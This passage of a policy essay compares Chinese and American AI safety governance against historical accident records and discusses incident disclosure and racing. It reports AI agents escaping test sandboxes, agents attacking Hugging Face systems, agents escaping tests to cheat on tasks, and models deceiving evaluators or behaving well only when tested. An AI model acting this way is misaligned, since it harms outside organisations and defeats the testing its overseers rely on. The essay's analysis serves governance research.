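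Evaluators with different interests have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. In July 2026, British and American officials jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate protection against such misuse. CAISI's result is therefore unlikely to have been just American propaganda.

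### Independence and the power to halt

The CAC is more independent of AI developers than the Soviet nuclear regulator was of reactor designers, because it does not build models. But it answers to leaders who want AI used throughout the economy, and it issued the agent policy jointly with the planning commission, which is responsible for economic growth. The industry ministry has a stronger conflict of interest, since it promotes the sector and also houses two of CnAISDA's members.

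The group that writes the standards is also led by someone whose laboratory develops models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's AI safety working group, which first met in March 2026. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. None represents an organization outside the state system. The leaders have the technical expertise that a reviewer needs, and at the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Still, a standard-setter who runs a laboratory may hesitate to write a rule that his own staff would struggle to meet.

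The Chinese state can stop an AI product, as it showed when it delayed chatbots in 2023. By late October 2026 it had also introduced export controls on AI. But there is no well-documented case in which it stopped a model because a test had revealed a catastrophic danger. The American government has also used export controls on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026).

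No regulator can effectively halt an open-weight model after its weights are published. UK AISI points out that people can then remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors, and the developer can never withdraw the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which left outside testers 11 days to examine it before then.

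### Silence about incidents

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems during a cyber test. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Although the failure was its own, the institute described it in its *Incident Report* (2026) and published a full technical account.

Comparable public reports from Chinese developers are hard to find. When researchers said in August that Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing sandbox, Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. According to GCSP's article, Chinese frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents, but reports to a regulator may not reach other developers, and TC260's framework cannot compel developers to file them.

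The lack of incident reports from Chinese AI developers is informative only if they would be likely to publish incidents that occurred. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a developer had a serious incident this year. If it would publish nine incidents in ten, the absence of a report lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it would publish only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 47 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but Chinese developers are probably closer to the second case, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either that they have had no incidents or that they are hiding many.

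The companies that have not fulfilled their Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks. A missing framework is good evidence that a company broke that promise, though its engineers may still run careful tests in private. Outsiders also know little about what happens to employees at these companies who report dangerous results.

### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Sheehan explains that an official who uses it may mean a cyberattack, a politically sensitive answer or a model that escapes control. Critics and sympathetic observers can therefore read the same policy and disagree about its purpose.

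Remler argues that the rules mainly secure political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) acknowledges the value of dialogue on catastrophic risk, but argues that the party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the official view of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The registration tests support this reading because the binding numerical thresholds apply to content.

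Sheehan argued in 2024 that concern in China about extreme AI risks was real and growing. Prominent scientists voiced it first, and in July 2024 the party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety. They listed it with measures on disasters, drug safety and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section, so they evidently had more than censorship in mind. Singer and colleagues also thought CnAISDA's experts were genuinely worried, but that the government backed the association mainly to gain a voice abroad.

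Later evidence strengthens Sheehan's case. TC260's experts described models that deceive their evaluators, which they would not need to do if they cared only about forbidden opinions. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. But the think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

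The motive behind even a strict measure can be unclear. Commenting on talk of export controls in July 2026, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether officials feared uncontrolled AI or the loss of Chinese technology to foreigners. The mandatory agent standard should be easier to interpret. If it requires developers to prove before release that they can shut an agent down, and lets an outside tester fail them, then officials will have given loss of control the same legal status as forbidden content.

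## What the record implies for state-run frontier AI

Bill Drexel, a former fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has argued that an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China than elsewhere. Much of his evidence comes from past accidents, including Chernobyl, the Wenzhou collision and the 1996 crash of Intelsat 708. He and Hannah Kelley set out the argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, describes an "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating from China. His *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) uses the argument to support a policy of outcompeting China.

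### Testing the argument about China

Drexel and Kelley rely on three premises:

1. Chinese censors suppress the memory of disasters, so the public cannot demand reform and business owners take risks with safety.
2. The government is forcing a sprint to lead the world in AI by 2030, and earlier sprints, above all the Great Leap Forward, ended in tragedy.
3. Officials hide bad news from their superiors, so accidents grow into catastrophes.

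The claim about suppressed memory is only partly right. After the Wenzhou collision, the railway ministry recalled the faulty signalling units, and the high-speed network's later record is good, although Drexel and Kelley write that the collision had a limited effect on public safety. The explosion at Xiangshui, less than four years after a similar one at Tianjin, would have been better evidence for their claim. They also cite a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Public optimism is weak evidence of how carefully engineers test a model. Soviet engineers, for example, made Soyuz much safer while the public knew almost nothing about its faults.

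The record of rushed state programs is also mixed. The Great Leap Forward shows what happens when officials dare not report failure, but it was mainly a farm and steel campaign and did not resemble a modern laboratory. The Intelsat crash followed a rush into the commercial launch market, yet the same rocket family later became reliable. Drexel and Kelley add that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the leader, which fits the Soviet Moon program.

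It is less clear that China is trying to build the most dangerous systems quickly. According to the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, with Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, the United States prioritizes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, while China concentrates on practical applications and wide deployment. Wide deployment has its own dangers, especially in power grids and hospitals, but they differ from the danger of losing control of a new frontier model.

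The evidence is strongest that authoritarian states handle crises poorly. Chinese officials covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. Seven million people had left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged, on 20 January 2020, that COVID-19 spread between people. Kahn also found that natural disasters cause fewer deaths in democracies. But AI incidents can unfold much faster than epidemics. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they gained administrator control of several of its computer clusters in under 13 hours. Few governments of any kind could respond that quickly, so the type of government would matter mostly in the following days, when other possible victims need a warning.

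Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still depend on how many dangerous systems each country builds. China Daily, citing the International AI Safety Report, put China's share of notable models at 24.2 percent in 2024. If every notable model were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, about a quarter of catastrophes would start in China. For most to start there, Chinese models would have to be more than three times as accident-prone as the rest. The accident statistics neither establish nor rule out a difference that large.

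Drexel and Kelley concede that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads the field. But they argue that a country can be dangerous without leading, because its developers can copy or steal advanced models and remove their safety features. This is a fair point, though it applies to anyone in any country who can download a model.

Some of their evidence is also dated. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel said that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral, and Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for standards was just for show. A year later, Sheehan found that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied to geopolitical competition.

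### The five mechanisms in a state AI project

The case histories suggest warning signs that are more specific than the type of regime. The table describes how each mechanism might appear if a ministry or army built frontier AI directly.

| Mechanism | In a state-run AI project | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A laboratory classifies a dangerous test result, and ministries that use the model never learn of it | Whether laboratories publish failures and warn one another |
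| Blame | Officials punish a tester or user for a fault in the model | Whether the official account names a design fault, and whether later models change |
| Punished warnings | A researcher who reports a bad result loses access to the project | Public resignations, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing |
| Targets | A minister sets a date for matching a foreign model | Launches before political anniversaries, or test periods that shrink after a rival's launch |
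| Dependent inspection | Testers answer to the official responsible for the launch | Whether testers have ever delayed a launch or published an unfavourable result |

The lesson about **targets** probably applies best to AI. Managers can easily measure a model's capability and release date, but not its tendency to behave badly in untested situations. Developers also measure part of safety, which complicates the multitask model. A laboratory that must reach a set refusal rate on forbidden questions has a reason to work on refusals and neglect dangers that no test covers.

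Secrecy could do the same harm as at Chernobyl, where the operators did not know the real cause of the earlier accident at Leningrad. Engineers who run a power grid with a classified model would be in a similar position if the model's developer hid a known fault. The fault would be easier to fix than the RBMK reactor's, though, because a developer that hosts a model on its own computers can correct it for every user at once, whereas engineers had to modify each RBMK separately.

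**Blaming the operator** may be easier with AI than with a reactor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes people who supervise automated systems as "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for people who are blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. After an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim. Investigators of an AI accident may struggle to disprove a convenient explanation, because a model does not always behave the same way when tested again.

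It is harder to predict whether AI researchers would be punished for raising warnings. Kelley says whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection. But good AI researchers are scarce, and a state that needs them may tolerate their objections, as Stalin tolerated Kapitsa's. Researchers at private companies can also leave for a competitor. A single national project would remove that option and make it safer for an ambitious researcher to stay silent.

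**Dependent inspection** could be worse in AI than in older industries. Engineers outside a ministry could learn how a reactor worked from textbooks and other reactors. People learn to evaluate frontier AI mainly by building it, as Barkett and colleagues point out, so outside inspectors have few places to train. A government could partly solve this by hiring inspectors from the laboratories, but those inspectors may hope to return to their former employers.

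### Where the comparison breaks down

AI faults can stay hidden, unlike most crashes. A model that gives subtly bad advice, or behaves well only during tests, does not show its developer the kind of visible failures that helped make airlines and rockets safer. In this respect AI is closer to a reactor or a chemical storage site. A model's users may also be spread across many organizations, none of which sees enough failures to recognize a pattern.

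AI models also change much faster than reactors. The RBMK's rods stayed in service for more than ten years after the Leningrad accident, whereas developers often replace a model within a year. Fast replacement shortens the life of some faults, although old copies of a model can stay in use if its weights were published. But it also prevents the slow improvement that made Soyuz reliable, because engineers gain little experience with one design before they move on to the next. A good record with one model is limited evidence about a more capable successor.

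Most Chinese developers are companies. Their rivals can expose a weak model, and a failure at one need not halt the others. Chinese rules and safety bodies give the state influence over the companies without making them departments of a ministry. However, CNAS (2026) argues that the party-state does not tolerate independent power centres, so private ownership may offer little protection once leaders care about a result. The Soviet comparison would therefore be much closer if the government merged the leading laboratories, classified their work or gave them a deadline.

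### The same pressures at American companies

The record of democracies gives little reason for confidence. NASA, TEPCO and Boeing all discounted dangers that their own engineers had found. Kroll and colleagues add the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test that revealed the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

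Two papers published in 2026 find similar conditions in AI development. Barkett and colleagues looked for four mechanisms and found signs of all of them: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening oversight. Laboratories compete to release models first, treat an uneventful release as evidence that the next will be safe, and largely define and enforce their own safety policies. Safety researchers may discover a problem but be unable to influence the decision to release. Barkett and colleagues warn that a company could complete every required safety process and still drift toward disaster.

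These are only parallels. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases cannot show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. They acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. They also admit to treating company and state projects too much alike. They propose a useful test, in which changes to companies' safety policies should follow new information about risk if the companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are normalizing deviance.

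Kroll and colleagues cover more mechanisms, including constant rush and a reluctance to hear bad news. They argue that passing benchmarks cannot show that a model is safe in use, because accidents often arise from interactions between parts that all work as intended. Their account of Chernobyl is less reliable. They attribute the delay of the test to end-of-quarter quotas at nearby factories, but the test took place in April, which is not the end of a quarter. They also write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators, but the operators had broken the 15-rod rule. The wider argument does not depend on these errors, but they show how easily simplified accident histories get into writing on AI.

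### How developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

Judging a developer's candour requires knowing when an incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when it told the public. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and disclosure suggests concealment.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July 2026. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By Willison's timeline, OpenAI realized on 20 July that its own models were involved, and it said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore took about nine days to discover its models' involvement and one day to disclose it, though the discovery date rests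 on OpenAI's own account.

Hugging Face, the victim, had forced part of the disclosure. Once it had published, OpenAI could have hidden its own role but not the attack. Executives elsewhere in the AI industry then demanded more details, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

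The most serious delay came earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before. OpenAI either missed this warning sign or did not do enough about it. The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended) as of security.

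Anthropic's disclosures are harder to compare. The week after OpenAI's announcement, The Decoder, citing the research organization METR, wrote that Anthropic had reported similar incidents, in which agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. Anthropic reported these incidents itself, but one cannot tell how promptly without knowing when they happened and when it found them.

A comparable public account for Google that includes all three dates is hard to find. The lack of such an account is weak evidence that Google had no incidents, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

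METR also took part in the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, while outsiders had believed that only one or two had, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

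The inquiry was valuable but limited. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. According to Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026), the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks in May when the behaviour first appeared. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate or review the worst ones. Barkett and colleagues would go further and create a body like the American agency that investigates air crashes, which is independent of the industry and publishes its findings in full.

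Hugging Face could publish because it was independent of OpenAI. If a single ministry had controlled both the attacking laboratory and the damaged platform, it could have ordered both to stay silent. This freedom to publish is the clearest advantage of the American arrangement in the episode, and it depends on independent companies as well as elections.

### A secret American project

The United States could give up that advantage. Drexel reported in 2025 that the Trump administration was already considering an AI initiative similar to the Manhattan Project. Such a project would probably have a political deadline, and the agency responsible for its success might also choose its safety inspectors. Classification would hide test failures from other developers and most of the public, and an employee who took a warning to a newspaper could face prosecution.

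Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, identify another resemblance in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr observed that autocracies and military organizations both give more weight to the welfare of the regime or institution than to the risk each individual bears. Khlaaf and West also warn that military classification adds to the secrecy that companies already maintain.

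A secret project would not have to repeat every Soviet mistake. Congress could give cleared members and their staff access to its records, and an engineer who objected would not risk a labour camp. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program shows that inspectors can enforce strict standards inside a secret organization. But the government would have to give the project's inspectors that authority, because journalists, rival companies and most courts would know too little to compensate if it didn't. Britain's handling of the Windscale fire shows how readily an elected government can withhold an embarrassing report by invoking national security.

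### Racing and safety thresholds

Drexel believes China's weak safety culture is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk he examines. He therefore thinks spreading American AI faster than Chinese AI may reduce the danger more than limited diplomatic agreements would. He also fears that near-equal capabilities would start a race to the bottom, and wants the United States to extend its lead in computing power, data and talent. In American tests in 2025, DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than their American rivals, which supports part of his argument.

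But a lead does not guarantee caution. NASA had won the race to the Moon more than 16 years before the Challenger disaster, and its managers still felt pressure to launch. Chinese AI can also reduce the danger as well as add to it. According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model to help end the July attack.

Khlaaf and West object that AI companies and their supporters use the idea of a race with China to weaken safety thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone must act. They point out that engineers developed the first thresholds for nuclear power during an actual arms race. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, while AI companies promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and West want elected representatives and regulators to decide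 how much risk the public should accept.

Khlaaf and West's objection is strong as a criticism of who makes the decision, but a numerical threshold is useful only if engineers can measure the risk. The signalling unit at Wenzhou had the highest available safety rating and still failed dangerously. Khlaaf and West also dismissed fears about autonomous AI as speculative, a view that is harder to defend after the events of July 2026.

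Some writers also defend negotiation. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes a trip to China to discuss the loss of control over AI, and argues that both countries need to collaborate on the problem. Drexel is more pessimistic, but he rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risks "medium-low", higher than for the other three areas he studied.

A calculation shows why accident history is not enough to choose between racing and restraint. Suppose the main danger comes from whichever country first builds a very powerful system. Suppose also that China has a 40 percent chance of being first, and that an American system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the United States races harder, China's chance falls to 20 percent, but haste raises the American risk to 7 percent.

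| Risk if China is first | Total risk without racing | Total risk with racing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 7.0 percent | 7.6 percent |
| 13 percent | 8.2 percent | 8.2 percent |
| 20 percent | 11.0 percent | 9.6 percent |

Racing reduces the total risk only if the Chinese risk is above 13 percent. These figures are invented, and the threshold would change if American racing also made Chinese developers hurry. The accident record suggests that haste and secrecy can raise the risk in either country, but it does not show by how much, or how likely each country is to be first.
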